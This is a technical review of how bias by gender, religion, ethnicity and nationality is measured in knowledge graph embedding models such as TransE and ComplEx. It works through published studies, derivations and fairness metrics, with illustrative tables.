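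Representational harm is harder to measure because it concerns how a group appears. Kraft and Usbeck describe work by Mehrabi and colleagues (2021), who turned triples from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge, into sentences and had classifiers rate them as positive, neutral or negative. The classifiers rated several entities related to Islam as negative, but their ratings did not differ significantly by gender. This was the only paper in Kraft and Usbeck's survey that used an established classification of harms.

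Finding a gendered association in a model's embeddings does not by itself show either kind of harm. Whether harm occurs depends on what an application does with the model. Kraft and Usbeck note that bias in an application can exist independently of the bias measured in embeddings, so they prefer tests on the actual task.

### The assumption of neutrality

Some audits avoid choosing a standard by treating a gender-neutral result as ideal for every occupation. One measure that Kraft and Usbeck review places each occupation on a line between male and female and counts any distance from the middle as bias. It would count a model as biased for correctly associating nuns with women. The demographic parity gap involves a similar assumption, because it is zero only if the model predicts an occupation equally often for men and women.

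In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues train all embeddings to be neutral to gender by default, then add gender back in selected cases. The list of exceptions may be short enough for others to inspect, but someone still has to decide what goes on it. In their earlier paper on measuring bias, Fisher and colleagues declined to say which professions should be allowed to vary with gender, because the answer depends on the user and the application.

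The same assumption is common in tests of language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. A model could pass these tests and still wrongly deny that the US military draft applies only to men.

Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, from normative tests, which concern how it should be. They call tests that leave this open "correlation tests". One example compares the jobs a model suggests after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Many audits of knowledge graphs are correlation tests. If a model links women with nursing, the result is good or bad depending on whether the model was meant to describe the nurses in Wikidata or give career advice. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests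 useful for finding places to investigate, but too vague to settle when groups should be treated differently.

### Measures without validation

Kraft and Usbeck surveyed 18 papers published since 2010 and found that researchers had validated few of the proposed bias measures for embeddings. Most researchers accepted a measure if it produced associations that matched familiar stereotypes. This is weak evidence, because a researcher who expects "nurse" to come out female will notice when it does and may overlook less intuitive results. One analogy test gave "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson", but also ranked "Japanese entertainer" highly as a counterpart to "businessperson". Nobody had systematically rated how stereotypical the test's results were.

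A valid measure of gender bias would have to capture all the relevant aspects, including the treatment of non-binary people and the difference between hostile and seemingly benevolent sexism. Kraft and Usbeck doubt that existing measures do. They also found that papers rarely explain how to tell strong bias from weak bias, or weak bias from random variation, so a reader often can't tell whether a score of 0.1 should cause concern.

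The one exception they found was Du and colleagues, who compared their measure with the gender distribution of occupations in US census data and found a correlation. This is better than relying on intuition, but it uses the workforce as the standard. Agreement with the census suggests that the measure reflects who does which job in the United States, but it can't show which of those associations are unfair.

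## How unequal counts become a learned association

Unequal group sizes alone do not create an association between gender and occupation. Suppose a graph has 800 men and 200 women, and 100 of these people are engineers. If 80 of the engineers are men and 20 are women, 10% of each gender are engineers, so knowing someone's gender does not help predict whether they are an engineer. If 95 are men and 5 are women, a man is almost five times as likely as a woman to be an engineer.

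| Graph | Male engineers | Female engineers | Rate among men | Rate among women | Men's share of engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Unequal rates | 95 | 5 | 11.9% | 2.5% | 95% |

Kraft and Usbeck write that if most presidents in a graph are men, the link between gender and office "is assumed to manifest itself accordingly in the model". TransE's formula is simple enough to work out by hand how this would happen. Experiments so far support only some steps of that calculation.

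### Two directions of query

The query (?, occupation, engineer) means "Who is an engineer?", while (person, occupation, ?) means "What is this person's occupation?" The answers depend on different proportions. A list of engineers reflects the share of engineers who are men, so a list of 20 would have about 16 men in the equal-rate graph and 19 in the unequal-rate graph. It favours men in both. The occupation query reflects the rate within each gender, so it favours men only in the unequal-rate graph. A formula connects the two:

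men's share of engineers = rate among men × men's share of all people ÷ overall rate

For the unequal-rate graph, this gives 11.875% × 80% ÷ 10% = 95%. Group size affects this result but not the rates themselves.

In Wikidata12k, men and women are politicians at nearly equal rates, so the extract has almost no association between politics and men. Of the 715 politicians that Radstok and colleagues counted, 96 (13.4%) were women, about the same as women's share of everyone in the extract. When they had TransE rank the people most likely to be politicians, the top 100 consisted of 80 men and 20 women. Women's share of this list was higher than their share of the politicians, but an auditor who saw only the list might conclude that the model associates politics with men.

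Comparing raw counts can also hide an association. Fisher and colleagues measured how an occupation's score changed when they shifted people's embeddings towards one group and away from another. In their Wikidata data, 18 publishers were African American and 16 were Jewish, yet the model associated the occupation with Jewish people. They said the cause was hard to diagnose, but a difference in rates may explain it. The data had 16,280 African American people and only 1,588 Jewish people, so publishers were about nine times as common among the Jewish people.

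Nationality has the same effect. The data included about 390,000 people from the United States and 131,000 from the United Kingdom. There were more American guitarists than British ones (4,049 against 1,646), but the model associated guitarists with the United Kingdom, where they made up a larger share of the people in the data (1.3% against 1.0%). This reading assumes that the table's column headings were swapped, because as printed the table lists 37 Americans and only one Briton as life peers, a British title.

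Rates don't explain every result. The model also associated restaurateurs with Jewish people, although the data had only one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones, and the share of restaurateurs was twice as high among African Americans. With only one Jewish restaurateur in the data, this result may be due to chance.

### The pull between gender and occupation in TransE

TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, needs the head plus the relation to land near the tail. Write s for the vector of a male engineer, g and p for the gender and occupation relations, and m and e for "male" and "engineer". His two triples then require:

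s + g ≈ m, so s ≈ m − g

s + p ≈ e, so s ≈ e − p

Let m − g be the male point and e − p the engineer point. A male engineer has only one vector, so it can't be at both points unless they coincide. If the points are 4 units apart, the best position for his vector is halfway between them, 2 units from each, and the squared errors add up to 8. If training brings the points to 2 units apart, the squared errors add up to only 2. In general, the smallest possible sum is half the squared distance between the points. Every male engineer adds this same amount to the total error, so the more of them there are, the more the total falls when training moves the points together.

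Each female engineer pulls the engineer point towards the female point in the same way. In a simplified case, the female point is fixed at 0 on a line and the male point at 1, and each person has only a gender and an occupation and sits halfway between those two points. The pulls then balance when the engineer point is at the men's share of engineers, which is 0.80 in the equal-rate graph and 0.95 in the unequal-rate graph.

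Engineer is closer to the male point than the average for other occupations only in the unequal-rate graph. In the equal-rate graph, 720 of the 900 people who are not engineers are men, so the average point for other occupations is at 0.80, the same as engineer. In the unequal-rate graph, 705 of the 900 are men, so the average is at 0.78, while engineer is at 0.95. The table gives the squared error along this line for someone at the female or the male point, where lower means more plausible.

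| Graph | Person's position | Error for engineer | Error for other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Female point | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Equal rates | Male point | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unequal rates | Female point | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Unequal rates | Male point | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Gender affects how "engineer" ranks against other occupations only when the rates are unequal. "Engineer" then ranks lower for the woman and higher for the man.

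In the equal-rate rows, the woman's errors are much larger than the man's for every occupation, because men are the majority and all the occupation points lie closer to theirs. A ranking would not show this difference, but a fact-checking system with a fixed cut-off could reject more true statements about women even if the graph had no association between gender and occupation. This result comes from a simplified model with two facts per person, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions in which to reduce the error.

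Du and colleagues estimated that, for most female journalists, recording the person as "male" would make her occupation easier to predict. Their estimates for male journalists varied more widely, and other occupations had similar patterns. These findings are what one would expect if an occupation's point lies between the two gender points, with nearly all the women on one side of it and men on both sides.

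Du and colleagues also estimated how much each triple contributes to an occupation's association with gender. For singers, triples that directly link a person with an occupation made up about three quarters of the most influential 1% in either direction. Triples about men mostly strengthened the association with men, and triples about women did the opposite. When they removed influential triples and retrained the model, the actual changes closely matched the estimates. But their approximation gives zero influence to any triple more than two links away from the occupation, so they can't rule out effects from further away.

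Learned associations depend on more than gender counts. Du and colleagues compared TransE's average error for men and women in the same occupation, and treated the occupation as leaning towards the gender with the lower error. Singers leaned slightly male and animators slightly female, although 43% of the singers and only 15% of the animators were women. Comparing these figures with the share of women in the whole graph can't explain both results, because that share would have to be below 15% for women to be overrepresented among animators and above 43% for them to be underrepresented among singers. In Fisher and colleagues' results, bankers were more strongly associated with men than priests were, although the data had more male priests than male bankers and fewer female priests than female bankers.

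One possible reason is that other facts about a person also affect their vector. If two engineers are siblings, for example, the link between them constrains both engineers' vectors, whatever their gender.

The derivation also depends on a known weakness of TransE. *Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Embedding for Knowledge Representation* (2015) describes how the model gives nearly identical vectors to entities that share a tail, as all men share "male". Arduini, Noci and colleagues make the same point about gender in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020). They chose two later models, TransH and TransD, which transform a person's vector differently for each relation, so a man can be close to other men for the gender relation without being close to them for the occupation relation. Even so, a classifier could predict gender from these embeddings with 67–68% accuracy,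 compared with the 50% they treated as chance. The step-by-step derivation therefore applies only to TransE, but embeddings from more flexible models also contain information about gender. Graph neural networks can learn the association in another way, through the features of a person's neighbours.

### What false triples add

False triples push embeddings apart, which helps stop them all from becoming identical. *Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations* (2013), an early description of the method, also fixes the length of every entity's embedding at 1.

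False triples can also partly correct for group size. Suppose training creates each false triple by replacing an engineer with a random person who has no engineer triple. In the equal-rate graph, men make up 80% of both the true and the false engineers, so the pull and the push along the gender line cancel out on average. In the unequal-rate graph, men make up 95% of the true engineers but only 78% of the false ones, which leaves a net pull towards the male point.

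In practice, the correction is weaker. Du and colleagues' program draws replacements from all entities, and fewer than one in ten of Wikidata's entities are people. Most false triples would resemble (Paris, occupation, engineer), which carries no information about gender. Once a false triple scores worse than the true one by the required margin, it also has no further effect on training.

Missing facts cause a different problem. Suppose 20 women are engineers but editors recorded the occupation for only five of them. The graph then looks like the unequal-rate graph, and the other 15 women are among the 900 people whom the program can use as false engineers. If it makes one false triple for each of the 100 recorded engineers on every pass through the data, and replaces the person in half of them, it will choose one of these women about 83 times in 100 passes. Each time, training may push a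 real engineer away from the engineer point, and she has no true triple to pull her back towards it. If editors had missed the same proportion of male engineers, the errors would make the model less accurate without favouring either gender.

The gender relation has the same problem, and the errors are much more common for "male" than for "female". About a fifth of the people in Wikidata have no recorded gender. To make a false triple with the tail "male", a program could choose anyone not recorded as a man, and nearly half of these people have no recorded gender. If about three quarters of them are men, as among people with a known gender, roughly 35% of the supposedly false "male" triples about people would be true, compared with only about 6% for "female". These percentages are calculated from the June 2024 counts, and the effect of the errors on a trained model is unknown.

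Choosing which end of a triple to replace can reduce such errors. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (Wang, 2014) bases this choice on whether a relation links many heads to one tail or one head to many tails. For gender, replacing the tail is safer. Changing "female" to "male" in (Marie Curie, gender, female) gives a triple that is certainly false, whereas replacing Marie Curie with a random person might give a true one. Occupation is harder, because people often have several occupations and editors may have recorded only some.

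### People with few facts

In the simplified model, a person's position is the average of the points that their facts require. Gender therefore makes up a third of the average for someone with three facts and a tenth for someone with ten. If women have fewer facts than men, as in Wikidata12k, gender has more influence on their positions, and fewer other facts distinguish them from other women.

Du and colleagues derived a similar relationship for TransE. They estimated the effect of changing a person's recorded gender on the error for occupation o as:

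effect ≈ −4 ÷ (α × number of triples in the graph) × (s + p − o) · (m − f)

The last part measures whether the occupation lies towards the male or the female side of the person. The vector for "female" is f, and α is the number of triples the person appears in minus the average for all entities. The more facts the graph has about a person, the larger α is and the less the gender fact matters. Consistent with this, triples involving people with many links had almost no estimated influence on an occupation's association with gender.

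The formula is less useful for people with few facts. If someone has fewer triples than the average entity, α is negative, and Du and colleagues have to add a constant to make the calculation work. This matters little in their Freebase extract, where they say most people appear in hundreds or thousands of triples. It could matter a lot in an extract such as Wikidata12k, where people have only a handful.

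A single record also changes the rate more in a small group. In the unequal-rate graph, recording one more of the 200 women as an engineer would raise the women's rate from 2.5% to 3%, an increase of a fifth. Recording one more man as an engineer would raise the men's rate only from 11.9% to 12%.

Inconsistent labels can make groups smaller still. Arduini and colleagues found that DBpedia used several relations for occupation, and that the tails could be entities, plain text or whole lists of jobs. A model treats the entity "Writer" and the text "writer" as unrelated, so it has less evidence about each. If labels split the 20 female engineers in the equal-rate graph evenly among four versions of "engineer", each version would have only five. Arduini and colleagues also found errors such as a submarine classed as a person, and eventually cut their data from about two million triples to 200,000,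 keeping 11 relations that they cleaned by hand.

### Gender without the gender fact

Deleting every gender triple would remove the male and female points from the derivation, but proxy attributes can take their place. These are facts that carry information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. Given names, women's sports teams and women's colleges can all be proxies for gender.

Suppose 40 of the 200 women in the unequal-rate graph went to the same women's college. If they are typical of the women in the graph, only one of them (2.5%) is an engineer, compared with 10% of people in the whole graph. TransE has to place all 40 near a point for the college, just as it placed women near the female point, and almost none of them pull that point towards engineer. The model can then rank engineer lower for another graduate of the college, even if the graph doesn't record her gender.

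Names work the same way, but each covers fewer people, so a model may not be able to learn a pattern from an uncommon name alone. However, Wikidata also has entries for names, and it classes Alice as a female given name. A model trained on those triples could learn what Alice has in common with Maria even if no woman in the graph has a gender triple. Sports teams are strong proxies, but most of their members are athletes, so they reveal less about which women are engineers.

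Arduini and colleagues say that embeddings still capture gender when the graph has no explicit gender relations, but they give no separate accuracy figures for this case. Their other, indirect evidence is that their classifier predicted gender from TransH embeddings more accurately for people with more links. If the gender triple were the only source of information about gender, additional facts should dilute it and make gender harder to predict. The higher accuracy therefore suggests that other facts also carry information about gender. However, people with more links also get more training updates, which could make their embeddings more accurate in general.

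## Measuring associations inside the embeddings

Arduini and colleagues' classifier could predict a person's gender from an embedding, but it couldn't show which occupations a model associates with men or women. Tests built for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program learns for words from the text around them, were the obvious tools for that. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, published by Caliskan and colleagues in 2017, which checks whether a word such as "physics" lies closer to a set of male words or a set of female words. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

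Fisher and colleagues argued that such tests are poorly suited to knowledge graphs, because the models never use the plain distance between a person and an occupation. The mismatch is greater for models such as ComplEx, which transform the person's vector in more complicated ways.

Measuring the distance between "male" and "engineer" has a similar problem, because both are tails and the model never compares two tails. In TransE, adding the gender relation's vector to a male engineer's vector should give a point near "male", and adding the occupation relation's vector should give a point near "engineer". The gap between the two tails therefore includes the difference between the two relations, which has nothing to do with men or engineers.

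### Barack and Michelle Obama

Fisher and colleagues first tried to measure gender associations by taking a TransE model of Wikidata and subtracting Michelle Obama's score for each occupation from Barack Obama's. By this measure, the most male occupation was "zoologist", ahead of "President of the U.S.". "Ballet dancer" was also among the 20 most male, although the data had more female than male ballet dancers. "Military commander" was among the 20 most female, although the data had no female military commanders.

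They repeated the test with Donald and Melania Trump. The two couples' lists shared only three of the 20 most male occupations and one of the 20 most female. One of the Trumps' "female" occupations was "slovenist", a scholar of Slovene, which probably has more to do with Melania Trump's birth in Slovenia than with her gender.

The test fails because two people differ in far more than gender. Fisher and colleagues' TransE uses a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. The difference between Barack's and Michelle's scores is then (Barack − Michelle) · occupation, and every fact that shaped either person's vector can affect it.

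Fisher and colleagues also rejected averaging over many couples, although it would even out such accidents. They wanted to know whether gender alone raises a score. Far more men than women in the graph are military commanders, so the average would partly reflect the high scores the model gives people for jobs they really have.

### Shifting a person towards male

Their solution was to change one person's vector slightly and leave the rest of the model alone. Write s for the person, g and p for the gender and occupation relations, m and f for "male" and "female", and o for an occupation. The first step is to calculate how male the person is according to the model:

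maleness = score(s, g, m) − score(s, g, f)

The second step moves the person in the direction that raises this number fastest, which is its gradient:

new s = s + α × gradient

Here α is the step size, which Fisher and colleagues set to 0.01. The last step records how the score for each occupation changes:

change = score(new s, p, o) − score(s, p, o)

They averaged the change over everyone in the graph and ranked occupations held by at least 20 people. A positive average means that making people "more male" makes the occupation more plausible for them. For the female list, they swapped "male" and "female".

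They used TransE for Wikidata and ComplEx for a Freebase extract called FB3M, because training ComplEx on all of Wikidata would have cost too much. These are some of the occupations in Fisher and colleagues' top 20 lists:

| Graph and model | Occupation | Leans | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, TransE | Military commander | Male | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Banker | Male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
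| Wikidata, TransE | Engineer | Male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Homekeeper | Female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Activist | Female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Nurse | Female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |
| Freebase, ComplEx | Trumpeter | Male | 0.161 | 346 | 6 |
| Freebase, ComplEx | Statistician | Male | 0.103 | 205 | 3 |
| Freebase, ComplEx | Nurse | Female | 0.152 | 20 | 185 |
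| Freebase, ComplEx | Memoirist | Female | 0.148 | 35 | 30 |

"Military commander" is now on the male side, and the lists are much more plausible than the Obamas'. Fisher and colleagues report a strong but imperfect correlation between the scores and the counts. Activists score slightly higher than nurses, although 61% of activists and 90% of nurses are women. Memoirists have a female-leaning score although a small majority of them are men, probably because women are a minority in the extract as a whole.

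Fisher and colleagues also trained TransE on FB3M, but left a systematic comparison with ComplEx to future work. In a rough comparison of their published lists, the two models share 12 of the 20 most female occupations on this dataset, but only four of the 20 most male.

### Ethnicity, religion and nationality

The same method works for any two values of a sensitive attribute. For TransE on Wikidata, the results included:

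| Comparison | Occupation | Leans towards | Score | People in that group | People in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish and African American | Entrepreneur | Jewish | 0.108 | 50 | 66 |
| Jewish and African American | Economist | Jewish | 0.104 | 27 | 15 |
| Jewish and African American | Rapper | African American | 0.094 | 900 | 1 |
| Catholic and Muslim | Catholic priest | Catholic | 0.361 | 26,860 | 0 |
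| Catholic and Muslim | Editor | Catholic | 0.261 | 117 | 18 |
| Catholic and Muslim | Terrorist | Muslim | 0.066 | 37 | 1 |
| UK and US | Barrister | UK | 0.080 | 260 | 5 |
| UK and US | Scientist | UK | 0.054 | 169 | 881 |
| UK and US | Professional wrestler | US | 0.132 | 1,790 | 150 |

The counts for barristers and scientists again assume that the original column headings were swapped.

Some of these associations are true by definition, such as the one for Catholic priests. Fisher and colleagues single out "economist" and "entrepreneur" as potentially harmful stereotypes. Economists are about 18 times as common among the Jewish people in the data as among the African Americans, although the raw counts look balanced. The result for "terrorist" depends on which people Wikidata's editors chose to give that occupation.

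Occupation rates don't explain why the model associates "scientist" with the UK, since about 0.23% of the Americans in the data are scientists and only 0.13% of the Britons. Associations can also depend on the graph. In the Freebase extract, "scientist" was among the occupations most strongly associated with Muslims relative to Catholics.

### What the measure reduces to

A few lines of algebra show what Fisher and colleagues' measure computes. Their TransE score is:

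score(s, p, o) = (s + p) · o

The person's maleness is therefore:

(s + g) · m − (s + g) · f = (s + g) · (m − f)

The gradient of this expression is m − f, whoever the person is. The new vector is s + α(m − f), and the change in the occupation's score is:

(s + α(m − f) + p) · o − (s + p) · o = α(m − f) · o

Both the person and the occupation relation have dropped out. Here is a check with invented numbers, in which "male" is (1, 0), "female" is (−1, 0), the occupation relation is (0, 1) and "engineer" is (3, 1):

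| Person | Score for engineer before | Score after the shift | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6 | 6.06 | 0.06 |
| (5, −3) | 13 | 13.06 | 0.06 |

Barack Obama's vector alone would therefore have given exactly the same ranking as averaging over millions of people. Fisher and colleagues note that the result doesn't depend on α for TransE. This is true of the ranking, but doubling α would double every score.

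The algebra also shows that scores from different comparisons are not on the same scale. Catholic priest scores 0.361 for religion and nun only 0.174 for gender, but part of this difference may arise because the vectors for the two religions are further apart than those for the two genders.

The measure compares the vectors for "male" and "female" directly with the vector for an occupation. If all the vectors had the same length, it would rank occupations exactly as the word embedding test would with "male" and "female" as its only gender words. Fisher and colleagues were right that the distance between a person and an occupation is a poor guide, but comparing tails directly is valid for their version of TransE.

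For DistMult, the same steps give:

change = α × the sum of gᵢ(mᵢ − fᵢ)pᵢoᵢ

The subscript i runs through the positions in the vectors. ComplEx gives the real part of a similar sum, with the sign of the imaginary part flipped for g and o. Neither sum depends on the person's own vector, because a given shift in that vector changes the score by the same amount whatever its starting values. Both sums still include the two relations, so comparing "male" directly with "engineer" would give the wrong answer.

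The version of TransE that Du and colleagues use is based on squared distance. With a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, the change becomes:

4α(m − f) · (o − p − s) − 4α²‖m − f‖²

The result again depends on the person, but the person affects every occupation by the same amount, so the ranking of occupations is still the same for everyone. The estimate by Du and colleagues contains the same product of vectors, weighted by how many facts the graph has about the person. With plain distance, the standard score for TransE, the ranking can differ from person to person.

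### Projections and analogies

Kraft and Usbeck describe two tests that Bourli and Pitoura (2020) adapted from word embeddings. Bourli (2021) reports fuller results for TransE and TransH in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a master's thesis that Pitoura supervised.

The projection test measures how far an occupation's vector extends along the line through "male" and "female". The result has no sign, so Bourli uses cosine similarity to decide whether the occupation is closer to "male" or "female". The analogy test scores pairs of occupations x and y by how well they fit "female is to x as male is to y". A pair scores highly if the step from x to y is nearly parallel to the step from "female" to "male".

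| Test | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Shift, for dot-product TransE | α(m − f) · o |
| Projection | size of (f − m) · o, divided by ‖f − m‖ |
| Analogy | (m − f) · (y − x), divided by ‖m − f‖ × ‖y − x‖ |

The projection is the absolute value of the shift score, multiplied by the same constant for every occupation. The analogy score for two occupations is the difference between their shift scores, rescaled and divided by the distance between the occupations. If all three tests find that a dot-product TransE model links engineers with men, their agreement therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

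Bourli nevertheless found that the projection and the shift behaved differently. On FB13, a small Freebase extract, projection scores for occupations leaning Catholic or Jewish rose with the occupation's popularity (correlations of 0.58 and 0.45). For the shift measure, the correlations were 0.0 and −0.16. This is probably because Bourli's TransE uses plain distance, for which the two methods no longer match exactly.

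For gender, Bourli used a Wikidata extract with 1.7 million men and 336,000 women. Bourli measured the association in the data by subtracting the share of women with a given occupation from the share of men with it, then compared this difference with the projections.

| Model | Most male occupations | Most female occupations | Correlation with the data (male, female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Bishop, antiquarian, archbishop | Softball player, netballer, glamour model | −0.14, −0.07 |
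| TransH | Association football player, politician, American football player | Actor, singer, athletics competitor | 0.86, 0.87 |

Bourli attributes the poor match for TransE to its trouble with relations that link many heads to one tail. The choice of data measure may matter as much. The difference between the shares of women and men who have an occupation can be large only for common occupations. It is 0.156 for actors, but only 0.001 for an occupation that one woman in a thousand and no men have. In the simplified version of TransE, an occupation's position depends on the gender balance of the people in it, however few they are. TransE could therefore have learned that nearly all softball players are women and still show no correlation with this measure.

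For nationality, Bourli compared the United States with the United Kingdom on FB13. TransE linked American football players and lawyers most strongly with the United States, and philosophers and botanists with the United Kingdom. The correlations with the data were weak for TransE (0.28 and 0.17) and stronger for TransH (0.64 and 0.59).

Cosine similarity is less reliable for deciding which group an occupation is associated with. With TransE, it agreed with the data for 98% of the female occupations but only 75% of the male ones, and for 96% of the Jewish occupations but only 42% of the Catholic ones. A misplaced neutral point would produce lopsided errors like these. For distance-based TransE, cosine similarity ignores the difference between the two relations, which shifts every occupation by the same amount towards one side.

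Bourli's best analogies for TransE were "female is to model as male is to film director" and "female is to model as male is to engineer". Both scored 0.91 out of 1, so the steps between these occupations are almost parallel to the step between the genders. But the test can never return "female is to engineer as male is to engineer", because the step from an occupation to itself has no direction. The test is also limited to pairs less than 2 apart, to keep the two occupations related in meaning. By Bourli's figures, dentists and carpenters are 1.4 apart, so this limit still includes pairs with little in common.

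### Two models of the same facts

In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) applied the shift measure to people from 13 countries and regions. They trained TransE and ComplEx on the same 22 million Wikidata triples and compared each model's 20 most male and 20 most female occupations. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the two models' lists had no occupations in common.

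Longer lists agreed little more than chance would predict. Overlap is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The American data had 1,886 occupations, so two random lists of 80 would overlap by about 0.02 on average. The actual overlap was 0.01 for male occupations and 0.05 for female ones. Das and colleagues report much higher overlap for Kenya, at 0.70 and 0.63, but the Kenyan data had only 100 occupations, so two random lists of 80 would overlap by about 0.67.

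Both models predicted facts well. When they ranked a true triple against 50 false ones, TransE put it in the top five 79% of the time and ComplEx 94%. Two models can therefore both predict facts well but rank different occupations as the most gendered.

Das and colleagues also found that the lists varied between countries, and attributed this to social and cultural differences. For ComplEx, the measure can't support that conclusion. They used one model for all the countries, and an occupation's ComplEx score doesn't depend on the people in the data, so it is the same in India as in Brazil. The lists can differ only because each country's data contains different occupations, such as "sitarist" for India.

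### From scores to a deployed model

The size of a score has no fixed meaning. When Keidar and colleagues applied the shift measure to four models of one Freebase extract, the gender scores ranged from 0.010 to 1.566, partly because each model has its own scoring scale. Comparing these scores can't show which model would produce worse results for women.

A score also doesn't show how many answers would change. The 0.121 for bankers comes from a step of arbitrary length. Fisher and colleagues don't report how far apart men and women typically lie along that direction or how large the gaps between top-ranked occupations are.

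The shift changes only the part of the vector that points from "female" to "male". A deployed model uses the whole vector, which also carries traces of proxies such as first names. If women's first names lower their scores for "engineer", the model could rank female engineers too low even if the occupation's shift score were zero. Bourli can bring every projection to exactly zero by subtracting the gender direction from the occupations, but the arithmetic guarantees that result, so it doesn't show whether these other traces remain. An auditor has to run the queries and count the errors to find out whether a model misses women's occupations more often than men's.

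## Comparing a model's predictions across groups

To count a model's errors, an auditor needs people whose occupations are already on record. Suppose a model has to decide which of 100 men and 100 women are engineers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Engineers | 50 | 20 |
| Predicted to be engineers | 50 | 16 |
| Correctly predicted to be engineers | 40 | 12 |

These counts are enough to calculate three common fairness metrics, each a difference between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the model predicts "engineer", right or wrong. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in recall, the share of actual engineers that the model finds. The predictive parity gap is the difference in precision, the share of "engineer" predictions that are right.

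| Metric | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50 of 100 people (50%) | 16 of 100 people (16%) | 34 points |
| Equal opportunity | 40 of 50 engineers (80%) | 12 of 20 engineers (60%) | 20 points |
| Predictive parity | 40 of 50 predictions (80%) | 12 of 16 predictions (75%) | 5 points |

Which gap matters depends on the use. If a careers tool turned these predictions into advice, it would recommend engineering to half of the men and fewer than a sixth of the women, which is a parity problem. If editors used the model to fill in missing occupations, the recall gap would matter more, because the model would miss a larger share of female engineers than of male engineers. Precision matters to whoever checks the suggestions.

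### Why the gaps can't all be zero

The share of a group that really has the occupation is called its base rate. It is 50% for the men and 20% for the women. In each group, the four quantities are linked:

share predicted × precision = base rate × recall

Both sides of the equation equal the share of the group that the model correctly identifies as engineers. For the women, that is 16% × 75% = 20% × 60% = 12%. If the model predicted "engineer" equally often for both groups and had the same recall for both, its precision would have to be 2.5 times as high for men, because their base rate is 2.5 times as high. Prediction rate, recall and precision can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model finds no engineers.

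A model can still close any two of the gaps:

| Model | Men predicted (correct) | Women predicted (correct) | Parity gap | Recall gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 50 (50) | 20 (20) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal predictions and recall | 40 (40) | 40 (16) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal predictions and precision | 20 (16) | 20 (16) | 0 | 48 | 0 |

The model without errors does not satisfy demographic parity. The second model achieves parity by wrongly classifying 24 women as engineers, and the third by failing to identify 34 of the 50 male engineers.

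A small parity gap can also be a sign of a poor model. In Sasaki's Wikidata extract, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a model that made no errors would have a parity gap of 56 points. A standard graph neural network had a parity gap of only 2 points and a recall gap below 1 point. But its accuracy was 67%, about the same as if it had labelled everyone a politician. The gaps were probably small because the network made the same prediction for nearly everyone. FairSIN, a method designed to reduce bias, raised the accuracy to 73%, but the parity gap grew to 21 points and the recall gap to 14.

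Sasaki's YAGO extract has the opposite pattern. The model separates people in politics, government, education and academia from people in arts and entertainment. The first category includes 49% of the Western people and 47% of the others, so base rates alone would produce a parity gap of 2 points. The standard network had a parity gap of 24 points and a recall gap of 33 points. An auditor therefore needs the base rates and the accuracy to interpret a parity gap.

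### Ranked lists and exposure

All three metrics require yes-or-no predictions, but link prediction produces a ranking. An auditor can treat the top ten as "yes" and the rest as "no", but this ignores the order within the top ten, which matters because people pay most attention to the first few results.

*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) examines this problem in networks where a model predicts links between people, such as friendships. The usual parity score for these networks compares links within a group with links between groups. If a model recommends many links among men and few among women, the score may not show the difference, because both count as links within a group. Reordering the recommended links also leaves the score unchanged.

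Mattos and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of exposure, meaning how much attention each group gets from its positions in a ranking. Position k has a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1), so the first position counts as 1, the third as 0.5 and the seventh as 0.33. Their measure, Normalised Discounted KL-divergence (NDKL), compares each group's share of the top k results with a target share, for every k:

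NDKL = (1/Z) × the sum over k of D(shares in the top k, target shares) ÷ log₂(k + 1)

D is the KL-divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ, which is zero if they are identical. Z is the sum of the weights. The same calculation works for the query (?, occupation, engineer), where the results are people. Take two lists of five men and five women, with a target of equal shares:

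| Order of the list | Men in the top ten | Men's share of attention | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five men, then five women | 50% | 65% | 0.48 |
| Alternating, starting with a man | 50% | 55% | 0.16 |

Both lists would get a perfect parity score based on the top ten. The alternating list doesn't reach zero on NDKL because its first entry has to come from one group or the other. This has less effect on the score in a longer list, so NDKL scores are comparable only between lists of the same length.

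Mattos and colleagues confirmed the weakness of the parity score by arranging lists with fixed proportions of each type of link in the best and worst possible orders. The order affected NDKL but not the parity score. Their re-ranking method, MORAL, trains a separate model for each type of link, then fills each position with the type that brings each type's share of the list so far closest to the target. On six social and credit networks, MORAL had the lowest NDKL of the ten methods they compared.

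Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the work and supported its main claims, but found errors in the published code. For instance, the code calculated the target shares from the groups of individual people, although the measure is defined for types of links. The researchers corrected this before running their tests.

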